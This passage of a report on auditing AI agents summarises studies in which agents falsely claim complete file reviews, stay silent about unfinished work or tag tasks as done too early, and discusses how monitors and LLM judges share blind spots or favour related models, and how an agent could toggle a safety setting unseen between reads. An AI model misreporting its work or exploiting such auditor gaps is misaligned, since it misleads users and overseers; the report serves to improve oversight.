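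FaithDetector does not check the system's live state, which the researchers could not have restored from the transcripts. Like any method that relies only on transcripts, it would miss cases where a tool confirmed a change but failed to save it.

### Unfinished work and missing information

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents report when they leave work undone. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so every review was feasible. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

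A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. By that lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of opened files. Of the 774 incomplete reviews:

- 52.8 per cent claimed to be complete;
- 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap;
- 19.6 per cent admitted it.

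Models differed sharply in how often they falsely claimed full coverage and how often they left the gap unmentioned. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews and never left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the claim in only 10 per cent but left the gap unmentioned in another 66 per cent. A monitor that looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 far better than Claude Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 left its readers uninformed more often.

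Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for reviews in which the agent had opened every file. Reviews that disclosed a gap missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

Getting more of the work done did not make agents more candid in their reports. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, but 83 to 100 per cent of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

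These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the file collections large and interconnected partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Newer models still leave problems out of their accounts of their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

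Xu and colleagues measured omissions more broadly. They had an agent work through 37 coding tasks in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. At each stage, a language model turned facts from the full record of the run into questions, 4,799 in all. The same model, starting fresh each time, then tried to answer them from different amounts of material.

| Source of the answer | Correct answers |
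|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The agent could nearly always provide the information when asked, but a supervisor has to know what to ask. In the Django case, someone who read only the reports would have had no reason to ask about passwords.

The 48 per cent that readers could not recover is not an error rate, because any useful report leaves out most of what happened and many of the missing facts may not have mattered. To test this, Xu and colleagues had two language models pick out the questions that bore on a supervisor's decisions. On the questions that both models picked, reports still trailed the full record by 36 percentage points. The gap was 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the repair worked, so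 a successful outcome does not indicate that the report is informative.

In most cases, the report had mentioned the relevant matter but given too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test involving a fake database program but didn't name the two scripts involved or explain what each did. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact made no measurable difference to readers' answers. Rewriting reports at about the same length, with access to the full record, improved recovery by about eight points. This suggests that some of the loss comes from how agents write, not only from how short their reports are.

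### Progress reports before the end

An agent can also misreport its progress during a task, which matters because many agent programs use the model's own signals to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a telecom task that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the model declared the task done and the software stopped.

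Wang and colleagues had agents on tau2-bench's telecom tasks end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The first two stages cannot be told apart from the state, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

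| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often put the tag inside extra formatting that the scoring program rejected, so the table shows their results with that formatting removed. Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, so software that expected the exact format would have received no usable progress reports from it.

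When GPT-6 Astra mislabeled a task it had completed, it always chose the tag for an earlier stage, reporting finished work as unfinished. This is the opposite of false success. Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable difference in interpretation. Models with this pattern often withheld the "completed" tag until the customer confirmed that the problem was gone, or when the task ended with a transfer to a human. Under-reporting wastes time, but it is less likely than false success to leave a customer with an unsolved problem.

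In the middle of a task, too, most wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, such tags made up 82 to 90 per cent of the errors, and the rest claimed completion too early.

In a separate set of scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agents needed and told them that another system would handle the unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The agents may have meant that their own part was over, but a program that took "completed" to mean the whole task was done would still be wrong.

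### Why the rates differ

The published percentages use different denominators. Advani divides false successes by failed runs, and Smyth and colleagues divide misleading reports by incomplete reviews. Dividing by all the runs, reports or sessions examined brings some of the figures closer together.

| Measurement | What counts as wrong | Published rate | Share of everything examined |
|---|---|---|---|
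| Advani, airline and retail | Agent claims completion in a run that failed | 45% and 47% of failures | About 10% |
| Advani, telecom | The same | 3% of failures | 0.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review | 52.8% of incomplete reviews | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim, or silence about the gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of reports | 37.2% |
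| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of sessions | 0.1% |

Both ways of counting are useful. A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" wants to know how often such messages are false, which means counting false claims as a share of all runs that end in a claim. An engineer who wants to know whether failures will be noticed needs the share of failures that the agent disguises. A more capable agent can improve on the customer's measure just by failing less often, even if it is no more honest about its remaining failures.

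The remaining differences in the last column come partly from the threshold, as with the two SWE-chat studies, and partly from the tasks. Smyth's reviews were long and tedious, so there was more unfinished work to misreport. A coding report can contain dozens of separate claims, each of which may be wrong, while a claim about a bank refund depends only on whether the refund appears in the database.

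Having someone who can check the work may also matter. Advani's telecom result suggests this, and a result from Wang and colleagues offers weaker support. In a version of the telecom tasks with no simulated customer, where the run ends when the model declares itself done, some models left the goal unmet in as many as 63 of 114 tasks. That figure does not isolate the effect of checking, because a customer also provides information and help.

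The studies also differ in what they treat as the truth. Advani and Wang compare reports with the state of the environment. Yang, Smyth and Zhang compare them with the record of the run, as do Xu and colleagues when they measure omissions. The record can show whether an agent opened a file or ran a test, but rates based on it leave out reports that accurately repeated a tool's false reply.

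## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor that relies on the same false tool reply as the agent will make the same mistake. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two safeguards that should back each other up. Anything an auditor shares with the system it checks is a possible common cause.

### A dashboard that needed the failed service

On the morning of 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer entered one input incorrectly in a command meant to remove a few servers used in billing for S3, the company's file storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command also removed servers that supported the index of every stored object in the Northern Virginia region and the subsystem that allocates space for new ones. Both subsystems needed a full restart. S3 stopped serving requests at about 9:37 a.m. and returned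 to normal at 1:54 p.m. Other Amazon services that relied on it also failed.

For the first two hours of the outage, staff could not update the status of individual services on Amazon's public health dashboard because its editing console depended on S3. The dashboard therefore listed the services as operating normally, as eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reported. Amazon's staff knew about the outage and announced it on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard instead. AWS later changed the console to run across several regions, so it still depends on Amazon's cloud but no longer on a single region.

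### Software independence

A clear formal statement of what an independent audit should achieve comes from elections. A touchscreen voting machine without a paper record keeps only one set of votes, written by the same software that might be faulty, so an official who suspects an error has nothing to compare them with. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a standard to avoid this. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot make the election's outcome wrong in a way that nobody could detect. Rivest (2008) published the definition in nearly the same words in a paper with the same title.

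The definition allows the software to have faults, as long as evidence of their effects remains. A machine that prints a paper ballot for the voter to check can meet this definition, because a recount of the paper can expose a wrong total. Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without running the election again, for instance because the law accepts the paper as the official ballot. If officials can only detect the error, the system is weakly software-independent.

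Testing the machines more thoroughly does not meet the standard, because testing checks the software for faults rather than checking whether a particular result is correct. Rivest and Wack cite a system that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, which forced a partial re-run of the election. They doubt that testing machines in parallel with the election would have found the problem.

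Rivest and Wack also recommended dropping a rule, relevant to AI auditing, that US standards officials were considering. It would have let voters verify both of their records through software, provided that different vendors had made the two systems. They argued that voters would still be trusting software both times and that the rule would be hard to enforce.

The definition applies fairly directly to AI agents. An unnoticed fault in the agent or its tools should not be able to corrupt the state in a way that nobody could detect. A refund agent can meet this standard if the bank keeps a ledger that the agent cannot edit and someone actually compares it with the agent's claims. Rivest and Wack warn that a voting system loses its independence in practice if voters or officials find the checks too difficult to carry out.

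### What an auditor can share with the system

An auditor can be separate in one respect and dependent in another, so its designer has to check each shared part.

| Shared part | How sharing can hide a fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One bug produces a wrong result and then approves it | Which modules the auditor borrows from the system |
| Data source | The auditor reads a record that the system wrote or damaged | Who can write to each record the auditor reads |
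| Underlying model | The agent and the auditor misread the evidence in the same way | How often both miss a known fault |
| Credentials | One missing permission blocks both the job and the check, or the agent can alter the auditor's evidence | Whether the auditor has its own read-only account |
| Host machine | One outage stops both | Whether anyone notices a missing audit when the machine is off |
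| Alert channel | The fault also blocks the warning | Whether an alert arrives while the system is down |
| Owners | People who want the system to pass decide what counts as a fault | Who set the criteria, and when |

Wu's assistant provides examples of several rows. After the incidents described earlier, Wu built an observer, a program that checks the assistant's output each day for fabricated content. It runs on the same Mac as the assistant, so the observer and the watchdog that monitors it both stop running when the Mac sleeps. One shutdown cut off the last day of a planned fourteen-day trial. Automated tests on that machine also wrote invented failures into the observer's score history, about three times a day for roughly two months. Because of a fault in the alert channel, if the observer failed to write its daily report, the surrounding script would discard the error, send nothing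 and record the status as "ok".

In a small project, it is hard to separate the people who build an auditor from those who evaluate it. Wu and Claude built the observer and would also judge whether its alarms were right. To limit their own discretion, they wrote down the conditions for switching on live alerts before reading the data from a silent trial, and set the rules for analysing the live period before reading its data. The observer raised no alarms in twelve live days, so under those rules Wu had to report its precision as undefined rather than perfect. Setting rules in advance limits self-serving choices but does not provide an outside opinion.

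### The chance that two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two checkers examine the same faults, and they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. For each fault, let *M*₁ be 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 if not, and define *M*₂ likewise for the second checker. The product *M*₁*M*₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance of *M*₁ and *M*₂. Their correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

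P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1 per cent of faults get past both. If the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent, so 55 out of 1,000 faults go undetected instead of 10.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula and adds that the joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of the better checker, because they cannot both miss a fault that one of them caught. If the checkers miss 10 and 5 per cent of faults, the joint rate is 0.5 per cent when their misses are independent and 5 per cent when the weaker checker misses every fault that the better one misses.

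A less accurate checker can be the better one to add if its misses overlap less with those of the first. If one checker misses 10 per cent of problems, another misses 30 per cent, and their misses are uncorrelated, only 3 per cent go undetected by both. This calculation ignores false alarms, which will be more frequent in a system that acts on an alarm from either checker.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all faults, and every pair misses a quarter together, as they would if their misses were independent. If the third misses a fault exactly when the first two agree with each other, all three miss a quarter of the faults. If it misses exactly when the first two disagree, the three never all miss the same fault.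 In practice, Chen found that all 67 models in one pool failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent.

### Separately written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority answer wins. Engineers once hoped this would give them independent checks. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently.

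Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

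Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 shared failures.

An Irvine program failed all 323 tests that a Virginia program failed, along with 613 others. Chance would have produced less than one shared failure. The correlation between the two programs' failures is only about 0.59, because *r* cannot reach 1 when two failure rates differ. A moderate correlation can therefore occur even when one program shares all of the other's failures.

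The programmers had made the same mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

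The experiment covered a single problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

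### Shared errors among language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

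Models' errors can overlap more on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to when its members' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r* carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine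 judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Ambiguity explains little of the result. Some of Kohli's sentences were ambiguous, so "wrong" could mean siding with a minority of people, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

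Better models may not solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which fits Kim's result for accurate pairs. Both studies predate the current models.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

A judge can also be lenient towards its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a code test. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly mark the requirement as met if the output was their own. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

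Judges are also lenient towards related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same model's answers. In all four model families tested, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiar wording may explain part of this, since the effect shrank by 61 per cent once the analysis accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

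Hiding the author's name does little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doing so removed only about 8 per cent.

Some apparent favouritism may be incompetence, since a model that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to detect that its own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing judges with other models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99 per cent of the measured self-preference. On a general-knowledge test, seven of eleven models still had a significant preference for their own answers.

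### Whether another vendor's model helps

Choosing a different vendor's model as the auditor helps reduce leniency, because the auditor is no longer judging its own work or a closely related model's. It does much less to reduce shared blind spots. The table applies the joint-miss formula to published error correlations, assuming that each checker misses 10 per cent of faults.

| Measurement | *r*, same family | *r*, different families | Joint miss rate, same → different |
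|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% → 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% → 4.4% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 4.9% → 4.5% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% → 3.3% |

All the cross-family figures are several times the 1 per cent expected under independence. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different vendors, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

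Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to measure how often two checkers made the same error. With one type of probe, pairing checkers from different families instead of the same family cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, it raised the share from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two checkers came from different families.

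An operator should therefore test candidate pairs of auditors on known faults and count the faults that both miss. The auditors' accuracy deserves at least as much attention as their diversity. If each auditor misses 10 per cent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same fault 5.5 per cent of the time. Halving the correlation lowers that rate to about 3.3 per cent, while halving both miss rates lowers it to 2.6 per cent.

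Giving the auditor different evidence may help more than using a different brand of model. Two models that read the same confident closing message can easily be misled in the same way, but a model that queries the booking record has a simpler task. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured correlations between auditors that inspect an agent's state.

### The case for sharing some parts

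Separation has drawbacks, so Wu deliberately kept the observer only partly separate from the assistant. Three of the observer's five original detection rules import modules that the assistant uses, such as its ranking of source credibility, so that the two "cannot drift apart". Wu also added the observer to an existing daily job, because a new job would have needed its own schedule, status file and watchdog, and each of those connections is another place where a fault could go unnoticed.

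Wu did keep the observer's list of failure codes separate from the assistant's, but it fell out of date. It had three status codes, while the assistant's jobs had come to use others, including one that nine sources could produce when they failed to parse their input. If every job had failed that way on the same day, the observer would have recorded no serious problems. A separate watchdog would have raised the alarm, which also supports having a second checker. Wu's repair kept both lists and added a test that fails if they differ.

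As that repair suggests, an auditor can reasonably share the system's definition of a correct state, such as the list of valid status codes, while collecting its own evidence of the actual state. A wrong definition would mislead both the auditor and the system, so someone still has to review it.

Cost used to be the strongest objection to separate code. Writing *N* independent versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one, but language models have cut the cost sharply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. However, versions written by similar models may share their mistakes, so they are not necessarily independent.

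Separation can also deprive an auditor of context. Withholding the trajectory, for example, keeps the agent's account from swaying the auditor, but hides what the agent tried and why. An auditor that finds an unexpected record may then be unable to tell whether it is a fault or a change the customer requested.

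## Reading state: access, timing and coverage

Even an auditor that shares no code with the system it checks depends on other software to read that system's state. To read the `special_requests` field of a hotel booking, it could ask the booking service, query the database behind the service, open the database's files on disk, or copy the memory of the machine that runs the database. The software involved in any of these methods can return wrong data, so "direct" access only means that there are fewer layers of software between the auditor and the data.

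### Levels of access

| Level | What the auditor gets | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own interface | A booking with named fields | The service, including any cache of old answers |
| Read-only database connection | Rows and columns | The database, and the auditor's interpretation of the columns |
| Files and process tables | File contents and a list of running programs | The operating system |
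| Memory read from outside the machine | Bytes | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the auditor's map of its memory |

An auditor that queries the booking service gets the most readable answer, but the agent's tools usually call the same code, so a stale cache there could mislead both. A direct database connection bypasses the service and shows whether the database saved the request. But the auditor then has to interpret the columns itself, and it could pass a booking whose request is in a column that hotel staff never see.

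An auditor that reads files or lists running programs relies on the operating system, which an intruder may have altered. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) describe intruders who hide a malicious program by changing the command that lists programs, or the code behind that command. They propose virtual machine introspection, which means reading a virtual machine's memory from outside. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer, can read all of that memory. As long as the hypervisor is sound, programs inside the virtual machine cannot tamper with an auditor outside it.

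The Livewire prototype included a "lie detector" module. It worked out from outside the machine which programs were running, compared them with the machine's own list, and reported tampering if the two differed.

An auditor that reads a machine's memory from outside receives only bytes. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014) explain the resulting "semantic gap" between raw memory and things such as files and programs. To list the programs running on a Linux machine, the auditor has to find the records that the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps for each one. Each record holds the memory address of the next, so the auditor has to locate the first and follow the addresses, using the right layout to extract a name and an owner from each record. The layout can change with a different compiler or with a new kernel version, and new versions come out every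 two or three months.

An auditor can read memory accurately and still miss a running program. Linux uses one structure to list programs and another to schedule them, so an intruder can remove a program from the listing structure and leave it running. An auditor that relied on the listing structure would miss that program. Searching all of memory for anything that looks like a program record might find it, but that takes longer and can raise false alarms.

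Jain and colleagues consider the engineering problem of the semantic gap largely solved but the security problem open. Most tools take the memory layout from source code or a clean copy of the operating system and assume the audited machine uses the same layout. An intruder who controls the kernel could mislead these tools by swapping two fields. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) proposes training classifiers to recognise structures in raw memory. This could save work when layouts change, but a classifier trained on normal memory could probably be misled in the same way.

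Some cloud machines, called confidential virtual machines, now use hardware to block all outside reading of their memory, even by the hypervisor. This protects private data and AI model weights from the cloud company, but it also hides intruders from an outside auditor. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the program that reads memory inside the small trusted layer that manages these machines on Arm processors. On Arm's simulated hardware, it detected a real rootkit (software that conceals an intruder) hiding a program and altering the kernel's table of system functions. The design still relies on the processor and the management layer being trustworthy, and the paper does not cover attacks on that layer.

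Reading at a lower level is worthwhile mainly when the suspected fault could affect the levels above. An agent that can only edit bookings cannot alter the kernel, so a database connection is enough to check its work. An agent with administrator rights could change what the machine's own commands return, so reading the machine's state from outside may be worth the effort. A neural network's activations also need interpreting before an auditor can use them.

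### Reads from different moments

An auditor can read every value correctly and still get the wrong total if the values change between reads. Suppose account A holds 100 and account B holds 50, and the auditor checks that they add up to 150. If a customer transfers 30 from A to B after the auditor reads A but before it reads B, the auditor reads 100 and 80 and gets a total of 180.

| What the auditor reads | A | B | Total | True total |
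|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accounts before the transfer | 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Both accounts after the transfer | 70 | 80 | 150 | 150 |
| A before, B after | 100 | 80 | 180 | 150 |
| B before, A after | 70 | 50 | 120 | 150 |
| A before, B after, with 30 already missing from B | 100 | 50 | 150 | 120 |

The total of 180 counts the 30 twice, once in A before it left and again in B after it arrived. The total of 120 leaves it out. Someone who saw either total would look for an error in accounts that were correct.

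Bad timing can also hide a real loss, as in the last row. A fault has wiped 30 from B, leaving 100 in A and 20 in B. The auditor reads 100 in A, the transfer raises B from 20 to 50, and the auditor then reads 50 in B. The audit passes even though 30 is missing.

If two separate services hold the accounts, reading both at the same moment may not help. When the 30 has left A but not reached B, the balances are 70 and 50, and the 30 is in a message between the services.

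### Consistent snapshots

In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) showed how to record a consistent state of a system whose parts do not share a clock. They model the system as processes that send messages along one-way channels. In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth, and badly timed records can show two tokens or none. A correct snapshot includes the state of every process and the messages in transit on every channel.

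The method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work.

1. Any process can begin by recording its own state. It then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. If a process receives a marker and has not recorded its state, it does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
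3. If a process receives a marker after recording its state, it records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived on the channel after the process recorded its state and before the marker came.

In the transfer example, suppose A has sent the 30 and B begins a snapshot before the money arrives. B records 50 and sends A a marker. A records 70 and sends a marker back. Channels deliver messages in order, so the 30 reaches B before A's marker does, and B records it as in transit. The snapshot adds up to 70 + 50 + 30 = 150.

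A snapshot made this way may show a combination of states that never existed at any one moment. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have reached that combination from its state when the snapshot began, and then gone on to its state when the snapshot ended. The snapshot is therefore reliable for stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Missing money is an example, provided nobody replaces it. A shortfall in the snapshot means that money is still missing when the snapshot ends, while a full total means only that none was missing when it began. The snapshot is less useful for temporary conditions, because it could show two accounts overdrawn at once when that never happened.

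One weakness of the method for auditing is that each process records its own state, so the method coordinates the timing of the reports but does not check whether they are true. It also assumes that channels never lose messages or deliver them out of order. An auditor that reads the accounts itself needs another way to coordinate the timing of its readings.

### Transactions, frozen copies and repeat reads

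If one database holds all the records, an auditor can use a transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, to read them as of the same moment. *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level*, a section of the PostgreSQL database manual, discusses a bank that compares total credits in one table with total debits in another while both are changing. Under the database's default settings, running one query after the other gives an unreliable comparison, because the second will probably include transactions that the first missed. If the auditor puts both queries into one "repeatable read" transaction, both use the data as it stood when the first query started.

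The result is consistent but slightly out of date. An auditor that needs current data can lock the tables, which stops other programs from changing them until the check is over, but customers may have to wait. A transaction also covers only one database, so it cannot capture a company's own records and those of an outside payment provider at the same moment.

Operators often direct auditors to a replica, a second copy of the database, to avoid slowing the main one, but replicas can lag behind. If a replica is five seconds late and the auditor reads it two seconds after the agent saves a request, the field will still be empty, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent's report of success was false. Reading account A from the main database and B from the replica could also give the incorrect total of 120. The auditor can avoid these errors by waiting until the replica has applied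 the relevant change. PostgreSQL does not yet extend its strictest protection against conflicting transactions to replicas.

An auditor can work from a frozen copy of files and memory. The simplest way to make one is to pause the machine, copy everything and resume it. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, call a copy instantaneous if it captures every region of storage at the same moment. They note that operators cannot always pause a production server.

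A copy-on-write snapshot lets the machine keep running during copying. Whenever a program is about to change a region that the tool has not yet copied, the system saves the old contents first. Ottmann and colleagues show that this can produce a copy indistinguishable from an instantaneous one.

Copying a running machine's memory without either precaution is unreliable. Most tools copy from the lowest address upwards while programs keep writing. They may copy the page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory, and reach the memory those tables refer to only after the kernel has reused it. An analyst could then attribute one program's data to another.

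Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, cite earlier reports of inconsistent page tables in at least 20 per cent of memory copies. To measure the problem precisely, they replayed recordings of virtual machines and tracked every write the kernel made during copying. They concluded that inconsistencies affect all copies made while the kernel is still writing to memory, and can make an investigation's results unreliable. Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues (2023), in *As if Time Had Stopped*, found that memory copies of running systems can be consistent but usually are not.

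The substitute that takes the least work is to read the state again. If the accounts total 120 because a transfer is under way, another reading a few seconds later will probably give 150. Jain and colleagues describe a similar problem in kernels, where a data structure can be briefly inconsistent while the kernel updates it. Some introspection tools therefore wait for a mismatch to recur before they treat it as a fault.

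Repeat reads can miss real faults that last only a short time. An intruder who can predict the reads might also repair the damage just before each one. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues included a mode in which their system sets its own scan times and hides them from the hypervisor, which could otherwise warn the intruder.

Two identical readings do not prove that nothing happened between them. In their 2025 paper, Ottmann and colleagues point out that a value can change from 0 to 1 and back without leaving a trace. A counter that rises with every change would reveal this. An agent could switch off a safety setting, do something the setting forbids and switch it back on. Without a counter or a log, an auditor who read the setting before and after would see no difference.

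### Missing evidence

An auditor may find nothing because the effect it is looking for has not happened yet. For example, a refund might take an hour to appear in a ledger. The auditor then has to look again later, and someone has to decide how long it should wait before treating the refund as missing.

A deleted file may leave no sign in the final state, so the auditor needs a baseline, a record from before the run, to distinguish it from a file that never existed. Among the harms that a state-reading verifier missed in Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, one was missed because of a delayed effect and another because of a missing baseline.

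An auditor may also find nothing because it lacks permission to look. This happened in the longest failure that Wu recorded, in which the assistant's backup to an external drive failed for 60 days. The error meant "operation not permitted". Over several weeks, Wu tested six explanations:

- the drive's format;
- file ownership;
- access rules;
- interference from a background program;
- snapshot locks;
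- a physical disconnection.

The evidence ruled out all six. A repair to file ownership corrected a real fault but left the backup failing.

The cause was a macOS security feature that by default denies full disk access to jobs started by the scheduler. It also blocked the tools Wu used to list open files, access rules and snapshots. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic program logged as "normal/empty", so each blocked check looked like evidence that nothing was wrong. Wu found the cause in the operating system's log, which listed the denials.

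This was a common-cause failure. Wu changed the tools to capture error messages separately from results and to tag a blocked reading as `sandbox_denied`. Any auditor needs this distinction, because it can report a finding when it looked and found nothing, but should abstain when it could not look.

Some databases can hide rows from an account and return the rest without an error, so error messages will not always reveal that an auditor's access is incomplete. The auditor can first try to read a record that should certainly exist. If that record is missing, the auditor's other empty results are not evidence that no records exist. Finding the record shows that the auditor has some access, but other records may still be hidden.

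### How many records to check

An auditor that cannot read every record can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the records is wrong and the auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the probability that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5 per cent:

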